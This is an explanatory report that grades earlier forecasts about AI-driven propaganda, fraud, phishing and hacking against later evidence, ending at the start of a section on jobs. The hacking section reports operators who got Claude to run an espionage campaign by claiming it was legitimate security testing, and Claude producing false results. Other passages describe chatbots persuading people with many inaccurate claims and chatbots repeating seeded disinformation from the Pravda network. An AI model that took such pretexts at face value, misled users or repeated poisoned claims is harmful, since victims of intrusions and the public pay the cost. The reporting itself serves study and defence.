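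In September 2020, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) examined how easily GPT-3 could produce extremist text. McGuffie and Newhouse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had earlier needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to make GPT-2 write like a white-supremacist mass shooter. GPT-3 needed only a few examples. When asked about QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of Satan-worshipping child abusers, it gave neutral and mostly correct answers. After they showed it three questions with slanted answers, it replied like a believer to every question that followed. They thought OpenAI's controls were strong, but warned that copies without such controls posed a "significant risk for large-scale online radicalization and recruitment". They based this warning on the generated texts and did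 not measure how readers responded.

Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published the best-known forecast that same month in The Atlantic, with parts written by GPT-3. According to the extract on Election Law Blog, investigators often caught propagandists through copied text, repeated phrases and stolen photographs, clues that AI would remove. She predicted that "in time" operators much less sophisticated than the Russian government would be able to generate an "essentially infinite" supply of fake tweets and op-eds. Her standard for successful propaganda was low, and included making people cynical or confused about who was saying what, according to the passage quoted by Nieman Lab (2020).

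The most careful study was *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers tested GPT-3 on six tasks involved in disinformation campaigns. They reported that it excelled at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate-change denial, with little human help. It could expand a headline into a story and, in a small test, rewrite news articles with a different slant. It easily imitated QAnon's style, though the researchers could not say how followers would react. With a person editing, GPT-3 took minutes to write messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups.

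The sixth task was persuasion. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled.

This need not contradict Kreps and her colleagues, whose readers saw a news story. Georgetown's readers saw handpicked arguments for one side, and probably already had weak opinions about the sanctions. A larger experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, which Michigan Public (2023) reported while it was still early research, supports the Georgetown result. They showed 8,221 Americans real propaganda from Russian and Iranian campaigns, GPT-3's version of it, or nothing. About 24% of those who read nothing agreed with the main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's.

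The Georgetown researchers thought a flood of automated messages was plausible but not inevitable, and that it was hard to know whether foreign governments would want one. They told Axios (*The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, 2021) that no existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency. They expected a person and a machine to work together.

### The FBI's deadline

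The only forecast with a firm deadline was the FBI's notice of March 2021, which ran until September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In *FBI Warns That Deepfakes Will Be Used Increasingly in Foreign Influence Operations*, Sewell (2021) noted that Russian and Chinese actors were already giving fake accounts computer-generated faces. They kept doing so, and Meta said that more than two-thirds of the covert networks it removed in 2022 had probably used such faces. In March 2022, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news channel's website that showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, but it fooled few people.

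The FBI was right that influence operations would continue to use synthetic content. Public reports from that period do not seem to describe a significant foreign operation that relied on a language model.

### What AI companies found

The evidence on language models starts in May 2024, when OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that had used its products. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* lists five: two Russian, one Chinese, one Iranian, and one run by an Israeli company called STOIC. The operators used the models to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix code. Michigan Public reported that none had gained much of an audience, and that some of the few real people who replied called the posts fake.

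OpenAI measures reach with the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale runs from one, for a campaign confined to a single community on one platform, to six, for a campaign that provokes a government response or a call for violence. OpenAI rated none of the five operations higher than two.

Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups made the most use of its Gemini models for influence operations, mainly for research, translation and rewriting. Google had seen productivity gains but no new kinds of attack. In July 2025, Microsoft found more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries making fake content with AI, over twice as many as in July 2024 and over ten times as many as in 2023. Part of the increase may be due to investigators getting better at finding such cases.

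OpenAI's later reports describe operations that were more elaborate but seldom more successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of misuse, including covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The status reports described at least hundreds of staff running thousands of fake accounts, with help from Chinese models on their own computers. The Georgetown researchers seem to have been right, at least about China, that AI would assist these staffs without replacing them.

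In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian campaign to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts advertising the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators could have generated articles easily but chose to plagiarize, perhaps because real scholarship makes a better disguise. Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of category three.

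The Burke campaign is also a test of DiResta's claim that AI would remove the clues. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, and its English was probably good enough to do so. But one article on the site, most likely produced by older machine translation, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI first investigated the AI-generated posts and found the rest of the operation through them. People who use a company's chatbot leave records with the company, which DiResta does not seem to have considered in her 2020 essay. They can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers.

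OpenAI reports only what it finds among its own users, and it chooses what to publish. It can also have a stake in the subject, as in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI needs those data centres, and many Americans sincerely blame them for higher bills. OpenAI said it found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity, which makes the report more credible, since a finding of wide spread would have suited the company better.

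### State outlets, extremists and content farms

DC Weekly was a propaganda site that looked like a Washington news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked network. In September 2023 it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from other media. Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University reported in 2025 that the site then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, and that readers found them as persuasive as the old ones.

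In November 2023, DC Weekly also succeeded in spreading a false story that Zelensky's associates had bought him two yachts worth $75 million, which members of the US Congress repeated. The story had started in a video on an obscure YouTube channel. AI filled the rest of the site with ordinary-looking news, which may have made the story look more respectable, but a person had made it up and well-known Americans gave it an audience.

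The copies without safeguards that McGuffie and Newhouse warned about appeared quickly. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released an open model called GPT-J in June 2021. A year later the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a version on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism, and had bots post more than 30,000 messages there in a few days. Many users noticed something odd, and some argued about who was a bot. By late 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation, had collected over 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from extremist channels. There is no good evidence that any of this has recruited people on a large scale. Very few studies could detect such an effect, but extremists already had plenty of text without AI.

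People seeking advertising income took up text generators much more readily than propagandists did. In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 sites whose articles came largely from AI with little human oversight. By October 2025 it had counted more than 2,000. In June 2023 it found ads from 141 major brands on such sites, and Google's system had placed more than 90% of those ads. The brands probably did not know where their ads were running, because software buys most online advertising automatically.

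In January 2020 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in The Atlantic that text generators were already filling out "pink-slime" sites, which pose as local newspapers and publish propaganda. beSpacific's *Bots Are Destroying Political Discourse As We Know It* reprints the passage. Schneier was right about the method, but most of the sites that followed were made to attract clicks rather than spread propaganda.

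The marketing company Graphite used a detector to classify 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that, from late 2024, roughly half of new articles were AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is approximate. In a separate check, Graphite found that people wrote about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results, so few readers would find most of the AI-generated ones.

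### Is distribution the hard part?

Schneier wrote in *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023) that "the hard part is distribution", although he also expected AI to bring more countries into disinformation. A propagandist needs accounts that look real, other accounts to boost them, and a way to reach people who did not seek out the propaganda. Platforms look for such accounts and delete them. Kapoor and Narayanan made the same argument about election deepfakes. On this view, text generators make propaganda easier to write, but writing it was never the main obstacle.

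How much AI can enlarge a propaganda campaign depends on how much of the budget goes to writing. If a campaign spends a share *w* of its budget on writing, and AI cuts the cost of writing by a fraction *c*, the same money pays for a campaign 1 ÷ (1 − *cw*) times as large. Micah Musser, one of the Georgetown researchers, estimated in 2023 that a reliable language model could cut a propagandist's writing costs by up to 70%. With a 70% cut, a campaign that spends half its budget on writing could grow to about 1.5 times its size, and one that spends 90% could grow to about 2.7 times. Models have become cheaper since, but even free writing would only double a campaign that spends half its money on other things.

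The published evidence mostly supports Schneier. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, had plenty of content before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 Google acted against more than 50,000 instances of its activity, and most of its YouTube channels had no subscribers. In one operation that OpenAI described in February 2026, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference came from how popular the accounts were. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the threat reports, but the posts weren't randomly assigned to accounts, so the better posts may have gone to the more popular accounts.

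The argument fails where a platform shows people strangers' posts for free. DiResta and Goldstein reported in 2024 on 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, usually to gain followers or money. Facebook's feed recommended the images to people who did not follow the pages, and one image was viewed 40 million times. Most were sentimental pictures or odd religious scenes, such as Jesus made of shrimp. Political material might do worse, but a new page doesn't always need its own audience.

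Machine-written text can also matter where the recipient has to read everything, such as a legislator's inbox. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often than the students' emails. The US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on internet rules in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Companies and one college student submitted most of them without a language model, but identical wording helped to expose many of the comments, and a modern model could vary the wording.

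AI may also be making propaganda easier to distribute. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a Chinese-linked campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage their interactions on several platforms. In 2023, Schneier worried about "persona bots" that chat about everyday life for months and only occasionally mention politics. Investigators would find such bots much harder to spot than a site full of stolen articles, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

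### Experiments with chatbots in 2025

Nearly all the forecasts from 2019 to 2021 concerned text that people read, rather than chatbots that can also answer objections. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, was unusual in expecting AI trained for persuasion to become a political force during the 2020s.

In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, many of them at Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, published a study in *Science* covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued for one side. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a written message of about 200 words from the same model. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring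 the argument to the person added less than a point. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. It persuaded people by filling conversations with factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. A month later, over a third of the conversations' effect remained.

In experiments reported in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk, before the 2024 American presidential election, with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. A chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. These effects are large compared with that of the average political ad, which moves voters by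 less than one point.

These results reopen the question because they contradict the view that people are too set in their opinions for better persuasion to matter. Hackenburg's team also found that extra training could make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a state or political party could run such a chatbot without any company's permission.

But the researchers paid their participants to talk with a machine and told them that it was one. A propagandist would have to find people willing to spend several minutes in a political argument, and would also have to hide who was behind it. A chatbot that moves 10,000 people by 4 points each has less total effect than an ad that moves a million people by half a point. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) took this into account in two experiments with 10,417 people. They found that a chatbot was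 about as persuasive as a real campaign ad once a person was exposed to it. Including the price of getting people's attention, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, though ordinary campaigning is currently much easier to expand. So the distribution argument still holds, but it is weaker because chatbots already cost less per persuaded voter by this estimate.

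Propaganda might reach people through the chatbots they already use. The Pravda network, a group of Russian sites that mostly copies other pro-Kremlin media, was publishing at a rate of about 3.6 million articles a year by early 2025 but had few human visitors. Some researchers suspect that its articles are meant for AI systems. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots a different set of questions and found disinformation in 5% of the answers. They concluded that it mainly appeared where reliable sources had written little. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was pushing, so its higher figure is closer to a worst case.

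### Grades for volume, reach and persuasion

Forecasters were most accurate about the volume of generated text, though advertising explains more of it than politics does. They mostly overestimated how many people covert campaigns would reach. Experiments now show stronger persuasive effects than most forecasters expected, but nobody has found a campaign that achieved them.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | When | Scale | By and against whom | Route |
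|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: OpenAI (2019): automated fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | Borne out | Not judgeable: no date, though Clark says OpenAI thought it was imminent | Not judgeable: no quantity | Not judgeable: no culprit named | Partly borne out: with much better models and simple interfaces |
| Volume: CSET (2021): language models could help governments' staff write far more | Borne out | Not judgeable: no date | Partly borne out: output grew, but few outlets have been measured | Borne out: Russia and China | Borne out: people still choose and post the text |
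| Volume: FBI (2021): foreign influence operations use synthetic content by September 2022 | Borne out | Borne out: already under way | Not judgeable: no quantity | Borne out: Russian and Chinese actors | Borne out: mostly generated faces |
| Reach: DiResta (2020): AI supercharges propaganda operations and hides their source | Partly borne out: the supply is there, the audience mostly is not | Not judgeable: "in time" | Not borne out for known covert campaigns | Partly borne out: smaller operators have the tools, but states run most known campaigns | Partly borne out: better language, but AI accounts can expose an operation |
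| Persuasion: CSET (2021): messages from GPT-3 and a human editor can change opinions | Borne out in experiments, not shown in campaigns | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Not judgeable | Partly borne out: conversation works better than short messages |
| Persuasion: McGuffie and Newhouse (2020): models without safeguards radicalise people on a large scale | Not borne out so far | Not judgeable: no date | Not borne out | Partly borne out: extremists use AI, but its effect on recruits is unknown | Partly borne out: unrestricted models appeared within a year |

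## Did fraud, phishing and hacking with AI grow as forecast?

Forecasters writing before 2022 expected criminals to impersonate people with cloned voices and faces, to send phishing messages in bulk with each one tailored to its recipient, and eventually to automate the hacking itself. Criminals had a reason to use faked voices and machine-written messages even when political operatives found cheaper methods, because a thief can make money from a single victim while a propagandist has to reach an audience.

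Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, warned about fraud, phishing and hacking with AI. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their warnings have a rough deadline of early 2023. Most of the other forecasts came from companies that sell security products or advice, and these more often included a date and a number.

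### The energy company's phone call

Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech. This required only a small technical advance, since Lyrebird was already offering rough copies of voices in 2017.

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within the hour, and he did. The thieves called again to say the parent company had paid him back, and a third time to ask for more. By then he had noticed that the repayment hadn't arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused.

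The case is famous, but the evidence that AI was involved is fairly thin. It comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which described the fraud to the Wall Street Journal that August. The victim thought he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, copied his own voice with a commercial program, found the result convincing, and concluded that the thieves had used something similar. He was probably right, but a good mimic could also have fooled the victim. The security firm Symantec said that summer that it knew of three similar cases.

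Many people who wrote about deepfakes in 2019 did not consider fraud. *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026) revisits a post from that year and judges that it held up well on misinformation and on doubt about real recordings, but "completely missed" scams.

### Forrester's $250 million

In October 2019 the consultancy Forrester published the most specific forecast about deepfake fraud, stating in *Predictions 2020* that "Costs associated with deepfake scams will exceed $250 million in 2020". Its *Singapore Predictions 2020* gave this as a global figure, and Nextgov's *2020 is the Year Data Gets Weaponized* (2019) reported it as a cost to business.

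The forecast has an event, a threshold and a date, but it is hard to grade because "costs associated with" scams could include staff training and detection software as well as stolen money, and Forrester did not name anyone who would do the counting. Forrester's only example was the energy company fraud, but it wrongly placed the victim in Germany and attributed the fraud to "natural language generation", which produces text, not voices. It would take more than a thousand such frauds, at $243,000 each, to reach $250 million in one year.

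Nobody seems to have tested Forrester's figure. The largest known case from 2020 came to light in October 2021, when Forbes reported that thieves had used a cloned voice to persuade a company manager in Hong Kong to transfer $35 million, a seventh of Forrester's total. British banks recorded only £4.8 million in losses in 2020 from frauds in which someone posed as a company's boss, by any method.

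Forrester's later work also makes the figure look far too high. In 2023, its *Making Reality Unreal* reported that heads of corporate security weren't yet spending money to counter deepfakes, and predicted that budgets would appear once the fakes affected an organisation "in a material way". Both statements would be odd if deepfakes had already cost businesses $250 million in 2020.

### From voice to video

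In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing but was reassured by a video call with what appeared to be the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million. The police thought the thieves had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, so the fakes probably did not hold a real conversation.

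Lawal and Jones reported in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* that specialists at a March 2025 workshop saw this fraud as part of a broader shift rather than an anomaly. The same month, a finance director in Singapore sent $499,000 to thieves after a similar video call, though the police recovered the money. The method sometimes fails. In July 2024, someone imitating Ferrari's chief executive hung up when the executive on the other end asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

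Criminals also found uses that the forecasters had not described. In June 2022 the FBI warned that people were using deepfakes and stolen identities in online interviews for remote jobs, often to get into a company's network. Its March 2021 notice, which covered this period, had warned of fakes that imitate existing employees but not of fake applicants.

### What the loss figures count

The first official American figures on AI and fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints containing AI-related information, with losses of $893 million. Losses from all complaints totalled $20.9 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), so about 4% of the losses had some link to AI.

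| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
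| Posing as government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |

The early forecasts were right that impersonation with AI would be profitable, but mostly wrong about whom scammers would impersonate. They focused on scammers cloning the voices of bosses and relatives. Victims of "distress" calls, in which a relative seems to be in trouble, reported just over $5 million in AI-linked losses, and business email compromise added $30 million, compared with $632 million from investment fraud. According to the FBI, investment fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to fake endorsements from celebrities and company heads.

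SecureWorld describes the $893 million as "a floor, not a ceiling", because victims can't report AI they didn't notice. This is the main reason to think the figure is too low. Someone who lost their savings to a stranger they met online, for example, can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

But some errors push the figure up. PPC Land reported that it covers schemes "referencing AI", so a complaint can count without anyone checking that the criminal used AI. A complainant may blame AI for an ordinary fake. Investment fraudsters also advertise imaginary trading programs that supposedly use AI to beat the market, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned the public about these in January 2024. A person who lost money to one would naturally mention AI, even if the thieves had used none. The FBI's tables also give two different totals for losses involving both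 AI and cryptocurrency, $659 million and $742 million.

Complaints that mention AI account for 7.3% of investment fraud losses, but victims can miss AI or report it wrongly. If every mention were correct but only one in five victims of AI fraud noticed the AI, the true share would be about 37%. If half the mentions were wrong and nearly all victims of AI fraud noticed it, the share would be under 4%. No published data can show which figure is closer to the truth. Even the correct share would not show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI.

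The Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This seems to be the uncertain $893 million figure adjusted for unreported crime, rather than new evidence about AI. It is about seven times $893 million, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total.

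The gap between measured AI fraud and commentary about it is much wider in Britain. The City of London Police counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims named AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) puts losses from investment fraud alone at £879.8 million in 2025. The number of AI reports grew from a very low level, and greater awareness of AI probably explains part of the growth.

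An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026) instead attributed more than £576 million in British losses to criminals' use of AI, about 60 times the police figure. The £576 million figure is the total for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. It comes from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), whose bank data have no category for AI. Tennant wrote in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* that AI was driving the growth "in large part", which the same data can't show.

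The banks' figures show that investment fraud grew, to a record £221.5 million, while impersonation fraud fell. Losses to people posing as a company's boss fell 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million, and losses to people posing as the police or a bank fell to £55.5 million from £137.3 million in 2021. UK Finance suggests that bank warnings and checks on the recipient's name work better against impostors than against fake investments that the victim believes in. Telephone banking fraud fell to its lowest recorded level, £7.9 million. UK Finance still considers voice recognition software effective, though a Vice journalist got into his own account with an AI copy of his voice in 2023. Voice cloning became common, but British banks made several of the frauds it suits best harder to commit.

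### Phishing in any language

Spear phishing targets a particular person, using details that make the message believable. In 2018 it took a lot of work because the attacker had to research the target and write something plausible. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off between how many people an attacker can reach and how well each message works. They wrote that more people could carry out such attacks, that attackers might become less choosy about targets, and that an attacker might not need to speak the target's language. Aviv Ovadya called a similar idea "laser phishing" that year.

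A scam message is profitable if the share of recipients who fall for it, multiplied by their average loss, is greater than the cost of the message. If one recipient in 2,000 loses $1,000, each message brings in an average of 50 cents. A criminal can't make a living from that by researching each person for half an hour, but can profit if software does the work for a few cents.

Before 2022, there was already some evidence that AI could help with phishing. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, John Seymour and Philip Tully presented a program that read people's Twitter posts and wrote them tempting replies with a link. In a two-hour contest, it tricked 275 of more than 800 people into clicking, while a journalist working by hand tricked 49 of 129. The journalist did slightly better per message, but the program tricked over five times as many people. In 2021, a team from Singapore's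 government technology agency sent phishing emails to 200 colleagues and found that those written with GPT-3 and other AI tools drew more clicks than those written by people.

Later experiments used better models and had mixed results at first. In 2023 IBM sent test emails to about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. Staff clicked on 14% of the emails written by IBM's experts and 11% of those written by ChatGPT. The experts took about 16 hours and ChatGPT took five minutes, so a criminal would still have had reason to use ChatGPT.

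In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, tested a system that researched each target online, wrote the email and sent it without human help. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Of those who got ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for the automated system and 56% when a person corrected its work. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated system could be roughly 35% to 75%, but even the bottom of that range is well above 12%. However, the researchers measured clicks rather than thefts, and the volunteers had signed up for a study.

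In a longer comparison, the security firm Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, found its AI 31% less effective than its human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective in March 2025. AI phishing therefore became practical by about the end of the five years Brundage and colleagues considered, and it matched experts a little later.

Criminals clearly use AI's language ability. Lawal and Jones described romance scammers who test different phrasings with chatbots and use AI translation to talk to several victims at once. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that were used to translate messages for romance and investment scams. But AI has not replaced the workers behind these scams. Organised groups still run compounds staffed by trafficked people, who now have better tools.

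It is less clear that AI has increased phishing. The FBI received 298,878 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2023 and 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. People over 60 made 1% of these complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025. This jump suggests that the FBI changed how it sorts complaints, so the trend is hard to interpret. In Britain, the fraud detection company BioCatch reported a 140% rise in phishing attempts at nine financial institutions in 2025, in its foreword to UK Finance's report. Neither source shows how many of the messages AI wrote.

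### What 62% of a hundred people predicted

The best-known forecast about automated hacking comes from a poll of 100 people at the Black Hat conference in July 2017, run by Cylance, a company that sold AI-based antivirus software. According to Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017), 62% saw a "high possibility that AI could be used by hackers for offensive purposes". A heading on the same page put this in the next 12 months, and the introduction changed "could be used" to "will be used". TelecomTV's *“Weaponised AI” will be used to carry out cyber attacks* went further, reporting that the experts polled believed AI would be "a primary means" of attack within a year.

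The original version is so weak that almost any incident before August 2018 would satisfy it. The British security firm Darktrace said in November 2017 that it had seen an attack in India in which the intruder's software used basic machine learning to blend in with normal users. TelecomTV's version was wrong. WannaCry and NotPetya, the most destructive attacks of 2017, had spread automatically without any AI, and nothing in the following year suggests that AI became a primary method of attack.

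The 62% is the share of respondents who chose "high possibility", not a probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated from it. With 100 people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even for a random sample, which visitors to a security conference are not. On an IBM blog that December, Shane Schick (2017) reported a similar poll by the security firm Webroot, in which more than 91% of over 400 experts were worried about facing AI attacks soon. But 87% said their own companies already used AI for defence, which suggests that defenders were ahead of attackers in adopting it at that point.

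Automated hacking had worked in a laboratory by then. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems found and repaired flaws in one another's programs without human help. But the contest used specially written programs that were much simpler than a real company's network.

### AI agents that carry out intrusions

An intrusion usually requires a long series of steps, and one mistake can end it. If a program gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 20 steps only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes them about 82% of the time. Phishing can succeed despite far more failures, because a message that fails with 19 people out of 20 can still make money. This is probably the main reason AI fraud came years before capable AI hacking.

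AI became more reliable at hacking in the mid-2020s. In 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois gave an agent based on GPT-4 a set of 15 known security flaws. It exploited 87% of them with their public descriptions and 7% without them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

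In November 2025 Anthropic described what it believed was the first large espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. It had detected the campaign in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got Claude to help by claiming the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each intrusion. A few of the attempts succeeded. Claude also produced some false results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

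Several outside researchers objected that Anthropic had published too few technical details to check its account, and that the group had relied mostly on common hacking tools. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting its models as powerful and itself as vigilant. But reporting that spies had successfully misused its product was unflattering, and the case fits what others soon found.

In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The criminal seemed to have limited skills, got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually moved on to an easier network when one was better protected. This matches what Brundage and colleagues forecast in 2018, that AI would let more people carry out existing attacks, and faster. They were less accurate about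 how this would happen, because they had imagined criminals training their own machines to hack, while this criminal used general-purpose products that anyone could buy.

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI-enabled attacks to be hard to trace. So far, some have been easier to trace because the attackers, like the propagandists, left records with the company whose model they used. The published cases inevitably overrepresent attackers who left such records.

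In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave selected companies access so they could repair their systems first. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, but no model could have come close to completing it when Cylance ran its poll.

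This kind of hacking hardly appears in the FBI's loss figures. Of the 22,364 AI-linked complaints in 2025, only 130 concerned malware, ransomware, botnets or data breaches, with combined losses of about $6 million. These figures are an even worse guide to hacking than to fraud, because victims of an intrusion rarely know which tools the intruder used, and spies try to go unnoticed.

### Grades for the crime forecasts

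| Forecast | Did it happen? | When | Scale | By and against whom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2018): criminals impersonate people with synthetic speech | Borne out | Borne out: probably by 2019, within the five years | Not judgeable: no quantity | Not judgeable: no particular victims named | Borne out, though fake investments now bring in more than fake bosses |
| Forrester (2019): deepfake scams cost over $250 million in 2020 | Partly borne out: there were scams, but known losses were far smaller | Partly borne out: at least one large case in 2020 | Not judgeable: nobody counted, though the figure looks far too high | Borne out: businesses | Borne out: cloned voices |
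| FBI (2021): criminals increasingly use synthetic content by September 2022 | Borne out | Borne out | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: companies, but often through fake job applicants | Partly borne out: job interviews as well as phishing |
| Brundage and colleagues (2018): AI makes personal phishing cheap enough for mass use | Borne out in experiments; use by criminals is poorly measured | Partly borne out: practical by about 2023, as good as experts by 2024 | Not judgeable: no quantity | Not judgeable | Borne out: software does the research and writing |
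| Brundage and colleagues (2018): attackers may not need their victim's language | Borne out | Partly borne out: clear evidence comes mostly after early 2023 | Not judgeable: no quantity | Borne out: scammers with victims in several countries | Borne out: chatbots and AI translation |
| Cylance poll (2017): hackers may use AI within 12 months | Partly borne out: one reported case of basic machine learning | Not borne out for capable AI hacking, which came about seven years late | Not judgeable in Cylance's wording; not borne out in TelecomTV's | Not judgeable: no culprit named | Not judgeable |
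| Brundage and colleagues (2018): AI automates hacking | Borne out | Not borne out: 2025, not by early 2023 | Not judgeable: no quantity | Borne out: spies and criminals | Partly borne out: attackers misused commercial models and did not train their own |

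## Did the job forecasts pick the right occupations?

Forecasts about jobs contain far more numbers than warnings about fraud or propaganda. From 2013, researchers scored hundreds of occupations on how much of their work a machine could do, which is called occupational exposure. Governments regularly count the people in those occupations, so anyone can compare the scores with what happened to employment.

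Grading a job forecast involves three questions: in which occupations AI can do much of the work, whether employment in them fell, and when. A forecaster may get the first right and still be wrong about either of the others, because a high score does not mean that a job will disappear.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Their estimate, probably the best-known forecast about AI and work, depends on judgements about just 70 occupations.

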